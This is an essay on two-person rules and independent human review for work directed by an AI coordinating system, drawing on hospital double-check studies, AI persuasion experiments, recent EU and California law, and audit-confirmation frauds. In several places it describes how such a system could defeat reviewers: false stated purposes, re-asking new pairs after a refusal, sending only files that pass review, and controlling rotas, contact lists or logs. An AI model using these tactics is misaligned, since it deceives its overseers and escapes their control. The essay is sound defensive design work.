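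Some studies do report a benefit. In an older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, the error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 medicines with single checking and 2.12 with double checking. That is 29% fewer errors, or roughly one error avoided for every 1,160 medicines double-checked. The researchers questioned whether such a small effect mattered clinically. The intensive-care analysis found omitted doses in 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions and estimated a 30% reduction in risk. However, staff who have time for a second check may also have more time for everything else, so the check itself may not explain all of the benefit.

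A 29% reduction is less than one would hope for from two careful people. A second nurse who works independently and is as good at finding errors as the first should catch the same share of the remaining errors as the first caught of the original ones. The low figure therefore has three possible explanations: a single nurse's check catches under a third of errors, the second checks were not really independent, or neither check could have caught many of the errors, for example because they arose after both nurses had finished checking.

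A simulation gives some reason to suspect that the fault lies in how people carry out the checks. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians handled opioids in a mock-up that contained eight errors and hazards. The median participant identified or avoided six of them, but performed only one of the seven items in the double check. Just under half checked the dosage, and fewer than 30% performed any other given item. Staff in a simulation presumably know that someone is assessing them, so there is little reason to expect more thorough checks on a busy ward.

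*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* identifies the main obstacles as frequent interruptions, the lack of a second nurse, heavy workloads, crowded workplaces, and a feeling that the risk is low or the check is unnecessary. A coordinating system may control most of these. It can set the rota, decide how much work each person has, send messages in the middle of a check, and describe a task as routine. A system told to cut idle time could weaken the second check without forbidding it or having any bad intention, by filling every gap in the day.

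The hospital figures need some care when applied to AI-directed work because they concern honest mistakes. A coordinating system that gives a false reason may word it so that both people accept it, and the hospital studies don't test that. Staying alert is harder in hospitals, though, because at about three errors per 1,000 medicines, a nurse will check hundreds of correct doses for each wrong one. An employer that reserves the two-person rule for a few dangerous actions a week can expect more attention from its staff than a ward can for every high-risk dose.

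### Independent and primed checks

In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and works out the dose before comparing her answer with her colleague's. In a primed check, her colleague tells her the answer first, for example by holding up a syringe and saying "ten milligrams, all right?", and she agrees. Both nurses sign the same form either way, so their signatures don't show whether the check was independent.

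A short calculation shows how much the difference matters. Let m be the chance that one person misses a given error, and let c be the chance that the second person simply accepts the first person's answer. If their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, the chance that the error gets past both is:

m × [c + (1 − c) × m]

Suppose m is 10%. If the second person never just accepts the answer, 1% of errors get through. If she accepts it half the time, 5.5% do, and if she accepts it nine times in ten, 9.1% do, barely better than one person alone. These figures are illustrative, not estimates from hospitals, and they are optimistic wherever both people rely on the same faulty source, such as one AI system's summary.

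A second check can make matters worse, because the first person may relax. The survey of oncology nurses lists diffusion of responsibility among the objections to double checking, because each nurse may count on the other to find the mistake. Suppose the first person misses 10% of errors when working alone but 20% when she expects a second check. If the second person accepts the answer without looking half the time, and misses 10% of errors when she does look, 11% of errors get through, compared with 10% for one person working alone.

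Rewards and threats can also defeat an independent check. Two people who both want a bonus for fast work may each examine the evidence properly and then approve something they doubt. Having to win over both of them makes corruption harder and adds someone who might report it. But two people who share a reward also share a reason to keep quiet, and each can blame the other's approval. The submarine procedure addresses this by having someone outside the room hold the missing combination, and a firm could do the same by having the principal's own office hold a release code for its most dangerous actions.

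### Any two of five

Banks usually enforce the rule through software, in an arrangement called maker–checker, where one employee enters a transaction and a different employee must authorise it. Cloud computing companies have made this more flexible. Amazon Web Services, for example, lets a customer name a team of approvers and decide how many of them must approve a protected operation, such as opening a backup vault. The software then notifies the team and waits a limited time for their approval.

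This flexibility can remove the veto that defines a two-person rule. If any two of five people can approve an action, it may still go ahead after the other three refuse. Suppose each person would wrongly approve a harmful request 10% of the time, independently of the others. Two named approvers would both approve it 1% of the time. If five approvers all answer, at least two would approve it about 8% of the time. A firm can keep the convenience of a larger team by making any refusal final, so that extra approvers can replace people who are absent but not people who refused.

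### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to require human checks on certain decisions that involve AI, but a European rule and a Californian one require different numbers of people for the check.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act concerns biometric identification, which establishes who a person is by comparing data such as an image of their face with a database. Under the Act's *Recital 73*, which explains the rule's purpose, an organisation should not act on such an identification unless at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it after entering into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. High-risk systems in the stand-alone category, which includes biometrics, now have until 2 December 2027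 to comply, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The word "separately" brings the European rule close to an independent check, but the recital leaves several gaps. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may operate the system. The recital doesn't prohibit one from seeing the other's answer first. Automatic entries in the system's logs may be enough as a record of both checks, although a log can't show how carefully anyone looked. The requirement also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty, if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

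Even so, people who verify a face match have an advantage over people who judge a task from a coordinating system. They can compare the two photographs themselves and form a view without relying on the software's conclusion. A task's stated purpose comes with no similar evidence to check it against.

California's law on AI-assisted dismissals, SB 947, requires only one person to check the system's output. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. CBS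 News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* makes the law sound stricter than it is by describing it as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

The statute's weak point is that it lets the reviewer corroborate the system's output with the data that went into it, as well as with other evidence such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. A reviewer could therefore confirm a dismissal by rereading the records that led the system to recommend it. That may catch a mistake in the system's reasoning, but it is unlikely to catch false data. An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), the June text required a human reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation" and covered independent contractors as well as employees. Neither provision is in the final law.

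Employers may also argue about when the duty arises. The statute doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts litigation over the term. An employer that treats the system's score as one factor among several may conclude that it needs no corroboration. But once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and they can also seek punitive damages in court.

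Andon Market's August dismissal is a convenient test of the law because the shop is in San Francisco. If the law had already been in force and the company had relied primarily on Luna's recommendation, one person would have had to corroborate it, and could have done so from the attendance data Luna had used. That would probably have been enough if the employee really was late for 17 of 23 shifts. If Luna had recorded the times wrongly, the reviewer would have needed other evidence, such as other staff's accounts or the time someone switched off the shop's alarm. The statute permits the reviewer to look for such evidence but doesn't require it.

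| | EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | California, SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | At least two | One |
| When the duty arises | Before any action based on certain biometric identifications | When an employer relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee |
| What they must do | Separately verify and confirm the identification | Corroborate the decision |
| Evidence they may use | Not specified in the recital | The system's own data, or other relevant information |
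| If they can't confirm it | No action on that identification | The employer may not use the output for the decision |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

Both laws protect the person a decision is about. Neither covers a worker who receives a harmful task or the people the task might hurt. California came somewhat closer with a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025. It would have covered job assignments and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. That bill was still about fairness to workers, but a coordinating system could do the most harm to others through the work it assigns.

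### A specification for AI-directed work

An employer that wants a two-person rule for AI-directed work has to write its own, and should apply it sparingly. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American body that advises hospitals, ranks checklists and double checks only fourth among seven strategies for reducing errors, and recommends using double checks judiciously and in a standard form. A sensible rule would require a second person only when one person could cause serious harm that nobody could undo in time. Most cleaning, deliveries and office work would need only one person. The actions below would usually need two.

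| Action | What each person inspects | What each person controls |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous chemical | The label and quantity, the courier's identity, and the customer's confirmation of the order | One of two locks on the store |
| Entering a home or a secure building | The occupant's or owner's consent, and the work to be done there | One half of the entry code |
| Switching off an alarm or safety device | The device, what it protects, and the site manager's reason | One of two passwords |
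| Making a large payment to a new supplier | The contract, the goods, and bank details from a contact the firm already knows | One of two approvals at the bank |
| Removing a worker who has stopped or questioned an action | The worker's own account, and evidence that the coordinating system didn't produce | One of two signatures that payroll requires |

The last row is meant to stop a coordinating system from dismissing anyone who uses their veto. It requires more people and more evidence than California does.

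Both people should inspect everything in their row. If one looked only at the drum and the other only at the order, each would have to trust the other for half of the decision, as under separated duties. Both also need enough training to recognise a wrong label or an unusual request, as the Air Force requires of its crews. Someone other than the coordinating system should choose the pair, since the system might pick the two people most likely to agree.

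The form should make it hard for one checker to copy the other's answers. Suppose the coordinating system tells a storekeeper and a safety officer to release a drum of solvent. Each reads the label and looks at the courier's identification. They phone the customer together, using a number from the firm's own records, and ask what the solvent is for. Before they discuss it, each writes down what is in the drum, how much there is, who will receive it, and what that person will do with it. They then compare answers, and if these match each other and the order, each person opens one lock. Two tick boxes marked "checked" would hide any disagreement. If each release takes ten minutes and there are five a week, the two people together spend less than two hours a week on this. The firm should schedule that time itself rather than leave it to the system's rota.

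Either person can stop the action by doing nothing. If one of them is absent, unsure or slow to answer, the action doesn't go ahead, and silence shouldn't count as consent when a deadline passes. A person who withholds approval shouldn't have to give a reason at the time, because they may have a correct suspicion that is too vague to explain. Nor should they lose pay or future work for it.

A refusal must also stand when the system tries again. If a pair of reviewers wrongly approved a harmful request only 1% of the time, a system that could put the same request to 100 pairs would get at least one approval about 63% of the time. After a refusal, the coordinating system therefore shouldn't be able to ask another pair, reword the request, or split it into smaller ones. Only a named person on the principal's side should be able to reopen the request, after hearing from whoever refused it, and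 two people must then inspect it again.

Once work has begun, doing nothing can be dangerous. A half-finished transfer of chemicals, for example, may be more dangerous than a finished one. For such work, the firm should decide beforehand how to stop safely, such as by closing a particular valve, and both people should stay until the work is over. Although starting the work takes two people, either should be able to stop it safely alone.

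## When both reviewers depend on the same AI system

Two people can each check a request carefully, without seeing the other's answer, and still make the same mistake because they started from the same false information. Suppose a coordinating system asks a safety officer and a site supervisor to approve switching off a warehouse's fire alarm on Thursday night. It gives both the same reason, that a sensor is faulty and a contractor is coming to replace it. Both find this reasonable and approve, so the firm has two approvals that depend on a single message.

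Reviewers who depend on the same AI system are vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which several checks fail at once because they share a source of error. Similarly, two smoke detectors wired to the same fuse will both stop working if it blows, however well made they are.

### The arithmetic of a shared error

Let q be the chance that each reviewer misses a harmful request, and let r be the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, one reviewer's miss says nothing about the other's. If r is 1, they always miss the same requests. The chance that both miss a harmful request is:

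q² + r × q(1 − q)

If each reviewer is scored 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, each score has variance q(1 − q), and the covariance of the two scores is the chance that both miss, minus q². Correlation is covariance divided by variance, and rearranging this gives the formula.

The table uses q = 0.3. It also shows how often the pair would block a legitimate request if each reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of such requests and either one can stop the action.

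| Correlation (r) | Both miss a harmful request | At least one blocks a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9.75% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 30% | 5% |

One reviewer working alone would miss 30% of errors. Adding a second reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce this to 9% if their misses were independent, and to 19.5% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation were 1, the second reviewer wouldn't reduce it at all.

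The last column shows the downside of adding a second reviewer. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. Adding an independent reviewer raises the chance of stopping it by 21 percentage points, but also blocks about 47 more of the 999 legitimate requests. The firm therefore blocks roughly 226 legitimate requests for each additional harmful one it stops. That tradeoff may be reasonable for requests involving toxic chemicals or a fire alarm, but not for stationery orders.

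Correlated reviewers also cause fewer false alarms and seldom disagree, so they hold up less work. A manager who looks only at delays may therefore think the control is working well.

The formula is the same as for a nurse who sometimes just accepts her colleague's answer, with r in place of the chance that she accepts it. But reviewers who share a briefing can have correlated errors without speaking to each other. Suppose that for one harmful request in eight, the coordinating system's file contains no sign of the harm, so anyone who relies on the file will miss it. Each reviewer also independently misses one in five of the other harmful requests. Each still misses 30% overall, but both miss the same 16%, which corresponds to a correlation of one third. A third reviewer would reduce the share that everyone misses to about 13%, and adding more reviewers who rely on the same file could not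 reduce it below 12.5%.

Even that floor holds only if the files vary by chance. If the system had learned which files pass review, it could send only those, and then every reviewer who relied on the file would miss every harmful request. So a shared briefing can increase q as well as r.

### How far AI systems sway human judgement

Reviewers may share an error even if the AI system does not try to persuade them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Two reviewers who rely on the same machine will tend to miss the same problems.

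An AI system can also argue its case. The largest experiments on this tested political opinions and charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to.

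In the first two experiments, the AI systems shifted opinions by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. They beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In the third experiment, they beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans. The fourth experiment let people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

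The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from how much they can say. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

Across the experimental conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could also barely tell when their partner was making things up. The correlation between how much they felt this was happening and the share of claims that were false was only 0.05. A firm therefore shouldn't expect its reviewers to recognise a false reason just by reading it.

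However, the participants were judging policies, which have no single right answer, and they had no records to consult. A reviewer who wants to know whether a sensor is faulty can look at its fault log. So the experiments probably exaggerate how easily an AI system could mislead a reviewer who has good evidence, and are more relevant to one who has only the system's account. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again a median of ten months later, but a reviewer who approves something within minutes would do so before the effect faded.

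People seem less willing to obey an AI supervisor than a human one when an order is openly unfair. Researchers compared the two in four online experiments with 1,701 participants. In the first, participants played a personnel officer and proposed a pay cut for a single parent. Their supervisor then told them to make the cut $4,151, saying that single parents are absent more often. On average, participants moved 24% of the way from their own figure to the supervisor's if the supervisor was an AI system, and 31% if it was a person. By convention, this is a small difference, at 0.24 standard deviations (Cohen's d). In the fourth experiment, participants believed that another person's real bonus was at stake, and they moved 29% of the way for an AI supervisor and 40% for a human one.

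This reluctance gives reviewers only limited protection. Participants still moved about a quarter of the way towards an AI supervisor's figure, even though it had given them a discriminatory reason. A coordinating system that needed approval for a harmful task could give a harmless reason instead, leaving reviewers nothing openly unfair to resist. In one experiment, the human supervisor's advantage also disappeared when the researchers described the supervisor as lacking empathy and foresight.

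An AI system may have more influence when it gives reasons. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person in front of a runaway railcar to save five. Before answering, some participants joined a video call where actors posing as fellow participants all gave the same unpopular answer. Others heard that answer from a synthetic voice they took for an AI system. In some cases, the voice also gave a sentence or two of reasons. The researchers report that the voice had much more influence with reasons than without (d = 0.80), and that its influence with reasons did not differ significantly from the actors' (d = 0.22).

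They measured influence by comparing each person's answers with those of a control group that had heard nobody else's, and they interpreted a small gap as conformity. But they had written the actors' and the voice's answers to contradict the control group's, so a small gap would normally mean that the person had resisted. Unless the paper misdescribes its measure, the result could point the other way. The interviews do fit the researchers' interpretation, since people who heard answers without reasons often dismissed the AI system as undertrained, while some who heard reasons described it as a guide. Still, the effect sizes shouldn't carry much weight until someone clarifies the measure.

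Another of their results, which doesn't depend on it, comes from comparing the answers participants gave aloud with those they wrote on a private form. In the group with the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard an AI system give reasons. People under pressure from the actors apparently kept their own view and wrote it down. A private form can therefore preserve doubts that a reviewer is reluctant to voice in front of a colleague, unless the system has already persuaded the reviewer to drop them.

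An experiment about pay comes closer to a reviewer's situation. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people made iron pickaxes in a simulated factory in the video game Minecraft. After each of three rounds, a manager rated each worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. An AI manager that followed rules set by people paid 40% less than human managers did, without a detectable loss of motivation or perceived fairness. A second AI manager paid 60% less and reduced both. An employer therefore can't assume from a lack of complaints that a coordinating system is treating people properly.

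Dong and colleagues also showed some human managers the first AI system's recommendation before they gave their own rating. These managers chose the top rating 31% of the time, compared with 46% for managers without a recommendation and 1% for the AI system. Average pay fell from 29 to 26 cents, but this difference wasn't statistically significant, so the result is only tentative evidence that the recommendation influenced managers. If it did, two managers who saw the same recommendation would presumably both have shifted towards it.

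These experiments measured different kinds of influence, which may explain why they appear to disagree about whether people defer more to AI systems or to humans. The salary experiments tested whether participants would obey a short, plainly unfair order from a supervisor they knew was an AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues tested long arguments from a partner that participants couldn't identify. A coordinating system that gives a false reason would rely more on argument than on rank, so the persuasion experiments are probably the better guide. However, none of the experiments gave the same request to a pair of reviewers, so they provide no estimate of r.

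### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. In a passage quoted by Institutional Investor, he accepted that unreliable parts can form a reliable system if they are independent and work in parallel. But he worried that guards often aren't independent.

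Sagan argued that adding guards can backfire in three ways. The new guards may introduce a shared fault, for example if one of them works for the attackers and can disable the others. Each guard may make less effort because others are on duty. The people in charge may also feel safer than they are and take greater risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. Shared faults made the extra guards counterproductive, and reduced effort made this worse, but overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not observations of real guards. Sagan acknowledged that nuclear plants might still benefit from more guards. His argument shows that the size of a guard force needs careful thought.

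His warning applies somewhat differently to reviewers. A corrupt guard may be able to open a gate alone, but if a request needs both reviewers' approval, a corrupt second reviewer can't get it through without the first. In the formula, the chance that both miss a harmful request is never higher than q. A shared false briefing can therefore make the second reviewer useless, but it can't by itself make two reviewers worse than one.

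Two reviewers can be worse than one only if someone behaves differently because there are two. The first reviewer may become careless, as nurses can when they expect a colleague to double-check. The firm can also become overconfident. Suppose its only reviewer misses three of the ten harmful requests that arrive each year. The firm adds a second reviewer, assumes that the pair will miss only 9%, and lets the coordinating system handle three times as much dangerous work. If this brings 30 harmful requests a year, the firm expects 2.7 to get through, slightly fewer than before. But if the reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 5.9 get through, nearly twice the three that the single reviewer missed.

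A firm can avoid this mistake by not assuming its two reviewers are independent when it decides how much risk to accept. Until it has evidence about them, it should plan as if the second reviewer adds nothing and treat any benefit as a margin of safety.

### Briefing the second reviewer separately

A firm can reduce the correlation by giving its reviewers different starting points. The rules below follow from the arithmetic and the experiments, but researchers have not tested them as a procedure for approving AI-directed work.

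The second reviewer should work from source evidence, not the system's summary. For the fire alarm, she needs only a short form with fixed fields for the device, place, time and contractor's name. It should have no space for an explanation. She then looks up the alarm's fault log and maintenance contract herself, because the system could leave out an important document if it attached them for her.

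The first reviewer can still use the system's summary, because an AI system may notice something in a long file that a person would overlook. The system can't easily mislead a second reviewer who works from the sources. Suppose the system sent only files with no sign of harm. Two reviewers who relied on those files would approve every harmful request, but if the second worked from the sources and missed 30% of harmful requests, only that 30% would get through.

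Like the two people releasing the drum of solvent, she should write down her judgement, what she thinks the action is for, and which records support her view before she compares answers with the first reviewer. To change a refusal to an approval, she should have to point to a record she hadn't seen before, since a colleague's confidence isn't evidence. She should be free to change an approval to a refusal at any time before the action.

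The coordinating system should not send the second reviewer any messages about the case, including reminders, deadlines and news that her colleague has approved it. If she has a question, she should ask someone with first-hand knowledge, such as the technician who services the alarm. If she asks the system, it might just give her a more convincing story. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on people and AI systems working together, warns that an AI system can accommodate its users' expectations so much that it gives them false confidence.

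A firm could also limit the system's messages to the first reviewer to, for instance, 50 words. Limiting both length and speed removed the AI systems' advantage in the persuasion experiments. But the limited systems were still about as persuasive as well-prepared debaters, so a word limit for both reviewers would be a poor substitute for keeping one of them from seeing the system's account.

These rules conflict with ordinary advice about teamwork. Lou and colleagues consider it crucial for a team of people and AI systems to have a shared mental model, meaning a common understanding of the goal and of who does what. That makes sense for people carrying out a job together, but a common understanding that comes from the AI system produces correlated errors among the people checking the job. Reviewers should therefore each record their own understanding before building a shared one.

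Separate briefing is harder if the system directs the second reviewer's everyday work. It could tell her repeatedly for weeks that the alarm goes off for no reason, so that Thursday's request seems overdue. The system could do this without breaking the rule in any message about the case itself. The firm should choose a second reviewer whom the system doesn't supervise, perhaps from another site or the firm's insurer. The reviewer should also avoid asking a chatbot to summarise the contract if it runs on the same model as the coordinating system, because the two may misread it in the same way.

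The extra work is modest if the firm limits these rules to dangerous actions. If reading a summary takes two minutes and checking the sources takes 15, five requests a week add just over an hour.

In the fire alarm case, the second reviewer might find that the log shows no faults and that the contract includes no visit on Thursday. She would then refuse, even though the first reviewer had found the explanation reasonable. This check works only if the records are reliable. If the coordinating system writes the fault log, or if somebody has invented the contractor, both reviewers may believe the same false story even if the firm carefully keeps them apart.

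## Confirming the stated purpose through a separate channel

Source records can be false too, so the second reviewer in the fire alarm case may need to ask someone who should know about the work whether it is real. She has to reach that person through a channel that the coordinating system neither supplied nor controls, which makes the check an out-of-band confirmation.

Requesters often supply a verification channel themselves. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier reproduces two emails from senders who described themselves as autonomous AI agents. One email included a web address for verifying the sender. Opening that address would show only that the sender's website matches the sender's email. It wouldn't show that the sender was an AI system, and when a reader suggested that a person might be pretending to be one, Schneier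 replied that this was possible.

### The procedure

Suppose the system's request names the warehouse firm's operations director as the person who wants the alarm off on Thursday night, so that a contractor can replace a faulty sensor. The reviewer confirms this in six steps:

1. She takes the director's phone number from a register that the coordinating system can't edit, such as a list that the personnel office keeps under its own password.
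2. She makes the call herself and speaks to the director in person. If the director can't say, she calls whoever should benefit from the work, such as the tenant whose goods the alarm protects.
3. She asks an open question, such as "What work have you asked for at the warehouse this week, and why?" She doesn't read out the system's version.
4. She writes down the answer and compares it with the purpose the system gave.
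5. She ties the answer to this task and its limits: which alarm, which night, between what hours, and who will do the work.
6. She holds the task until the two accounts match. If nobody answers, or the director says "I suppose so", the alarm stays on.

An AI system that deals with staff and customers all day will normally have permission to update their phone numbers, so the ordinary contact list is unsuitable for confirming a job's purpose. Someone other than the system has to keep a separate list for confirmations, and should check any change of number by calling the old one. Confirmation from a contact added after the job began is poor evidence.

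The question should be open-ended because people tend to agree with what they hear. A director who is asked "We're calling about Thursday's sensor replacement, is that right?" may say yes because she assumes a colleague arranged it, much as a nurse may agree with a dose that her colleague reads out. If she has to describe the work herself, she can do so only if she knows about it. However, honest people forget details, so some legitimate tasks will have to wait.

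Comparing the accounts takes some judgement. "Swapping a detector" and "replacing a sensor" describe the same job, but "testing the alarm" describes a different one. The reviewer can ask further questions as long as she doesn't supply the missing detail herself.

Without limits on the director's approval, a system could use it for far more than she intended. It might present approval for two hours on Thursday as permission for the whole weekend, or for the sprinklers too. Her approval should lapse when the task ends or changes, and the reviewer should record its exact terms in the provenance log.

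The director, for her part, can't tell whether the caller is really a reviewer, so she should be free to hang up and call back on a number from the same register.

### Sender, authority and purpose

The person named in a request may not have sent it, may have had no authority to send it, or may have given a false reason for it. A firm needs different evidence to check each possibility.

| Question | What can settle it in the fire alarm case | What may still be wrong after a "yes" |
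|---|---|---|
| Did the director send the request? | The director, on a number from the register | She may have no right to switch off the alarm |
| Had she the authority? | The firm's written list of who may disable safety devices | Her reason may be false |
| Is the stated purpose true? | The sensor's own fault light, and the maintenance company's booking for Thursday | Someone may change the plan after the call |

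Most callbacks check only who sent an instruction and whether they had the authority to send it. Firms use them to catch impostors, who are exposed when the real person answers the phone. But a coordinating system usually isn't an impostor, so a callback about one of its instructions, like the Minuteman code check, passes a harmful task as easily as a harmless one.

Asking the principal to state the purpose is better than reading out the system's reason, but it still only compares two accounts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 harmful tasks reach this stage. In 60 the principal knows nothing about the task, in 25 the system has deceived the principal, and in 15 the principal is complicit. If callers read out the system's reason, and 30% of the principals who know nothing agree anyway, 58 harmful tasks go ahead. If callers ask an open question, and only 5% of those principals happen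 to give a matching answer, 43 go ahead. Whatever the numbers, a better question helps only with the first group, because principals in the other two will repeat the false reason, sincerely or dishonestly.

Confirming that a stated purpose is true requires evidence from outside the conversation between the system and its principal. This can be a physical fact, such as a fault light, or the word of someone who has first-hand knowledge and nothing to gain from the task. Even outside evidence cannot fully confirm a purpose, because a stated purpose is partly a claim about the future. A principal who sincerely wants solvent for cleaning machinery today may use it for something else next month.

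### How auditors ask a bank

Auditors have long worked on this problem. When a company tells its auditor that it has $10 million in the bank, the auditor writes to the bank to confirm the balance. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its current standard on confirmations, *AS 2310* (2023), applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

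Under the standard, the auditor chooses what to confirm, sends the request and receives the reply. If the bank replies to the company, the auditor has to ask the bank to resend the reply directly to the auditor. The auditor should write to someone who knows the facts, and should consider whether that person has a motive to mislead. A reply from an address other than the one on the request is a warning sign. The standard also notes that a blank form, which asks the bank to fill in the balance, may give more reliable evidence than a form that already states it. Fewer people may answer blank forms, because they take more effort.

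The PCAOB treats a spoken reply as a nonresponse, while the advice to confirm by phone serves a different need. A call is quick and gives the other person little time to prepare an answer, whereas a written reply records exactly what they confirmed. A reviewer of dangerous work can get both benefits by calling first and then asking for a short written answer, sent from an address in the register.

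Silence is also weak evidence. Some confirmation letters ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees, and under the standard, these letters alone are not sufficient evidence. Similarly, a coordinating system that tells the director "the alarm will go off on Thursday unless you object" cannot treat the lack of a reply as confirmation.

### The post office box in Cedar Falls

The fraud at Peregrine Financial Group, an American futures broker, shows why the rule about controlling the exchange exists. The firm's owner, Russell Wasendorf, misappropriated more than $215 million of customers' money and hid this for years with forged bank statements, although both the firm's auditor and its regulator wrote to the bank to check.

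According to the US futures regulator's announcement of its case against the auditor (CFTC, 2013), she let Peregrine's own accounting staff prepare the confirmation request and name the recipient. She mailed the envelope they gave her, which went to a post office box that Wasendorf secretly controlled. He forged a bank employee's signature on the reply.

The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, made a subtler mistake. It prepared and mailed its own requests, but took the address from what appeared to be a letter from the bank. The address was a post office box. The NFA's president, Daniel Roth, told the US Senate that this wasn't suspicious in itself because banks often use them for this paperwork (*Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*, 2012). Mailing the requests itself didn't protect the NFA, because the person under investigation had supplied the address.

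The NFA may have received the correct balance once. CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), filed against the bank, alleges that in May 2011 a bank employee completed the NFA's form correctly and returned it with a balance of $7.1 million. She also told Wasendorf and gave him a copy, and he sent the NFA a falsified version with a balance of about $218.7 million. Roth testified that the confirmation the NFA received that year showed an inflated balance. If both forms arrived, the contradiction alone should have stopped the examination until someone spoke to the bank. The complaint also alleges that Wasendorf had told the bank to discuss the account only with him, and that the bank's computer system contained a note that he had authorised no balance confirmations.

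The fraud ended in 2012, after the NFA moved to an electronic confirmation service and told Peregrine to authorise its use. Wasendorf did so on Sunday 8 July, and attempted suicide the next day, leaving a note that admitted the fraud. The NFA then sent Peregrine's staff to the bank and had the manager join a conference call. The account held about $5 million, whereas Peregrine had reported more than $190 million. The timing strongly suggests that the new channel prompted the confession, although Roth had an interest in crediting his own organisation with the discovery. He also described a planned rule that would let regulators look up balances online without asking either the firm or the bank.

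A call to Wasendorf would have confirmed his identity and his full authority over the account, but he would have repeated the false balance, which only the bank could disprove.

Other auditors have given up control in the same way. PCAOB (2011) found that auditors of the Indian technology company Satyam relied on management to send the requests, contrary to their own audit plan. The SEC, the American securities regulator, found that staff of the same group of audit firms "routinely relinquished control" of cash confirmations to their clients. At the German payments company Wirecard, the auditor failed for several years even to ask a Singapore bank for crucial account information, according to The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024). When the PCAOB replaced its old standard, it noted that inspectors were still finding problems with confirmations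 and that it had brought cases against auditors who had lost control of them, according to the Federal Register (2023). The old standard already required auditors to keep control, so a firm that adopts a confirmation procedure should expect its own staff to take shortcuts too.

### A familiar face on the wrong channel

Payment fraud shows how convincing a requester's own channel can be. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of the engineering firm Arup received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, telling him to carry out a secret transaction. Dezeen reports that he was suspicious at first but was reassured by a video conference with people who looked and sounded like his colleagues. He then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts over a week, according to South China Morning Post's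 *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

The police believe the fraudsters made the video beforehand from public recordings of the executive they were impersonating, according to the Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a June 2024 reply to a legislator. If so, nobody in the video could have answered a question. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the payment instructions by instant message.

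The fraudsters supplied the email, the meeting and the messages, though the employee probably took them as confirmation from several sources. Seeing several colleagues in the meeting was no better evidence than seeing one, because anyone able to fake one could fake the others. He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with head office. Doing so before the first transfer would probably have prevented the whole loss. If the transfers were of equal size, doing so after the first would have saved about HK$187 million.

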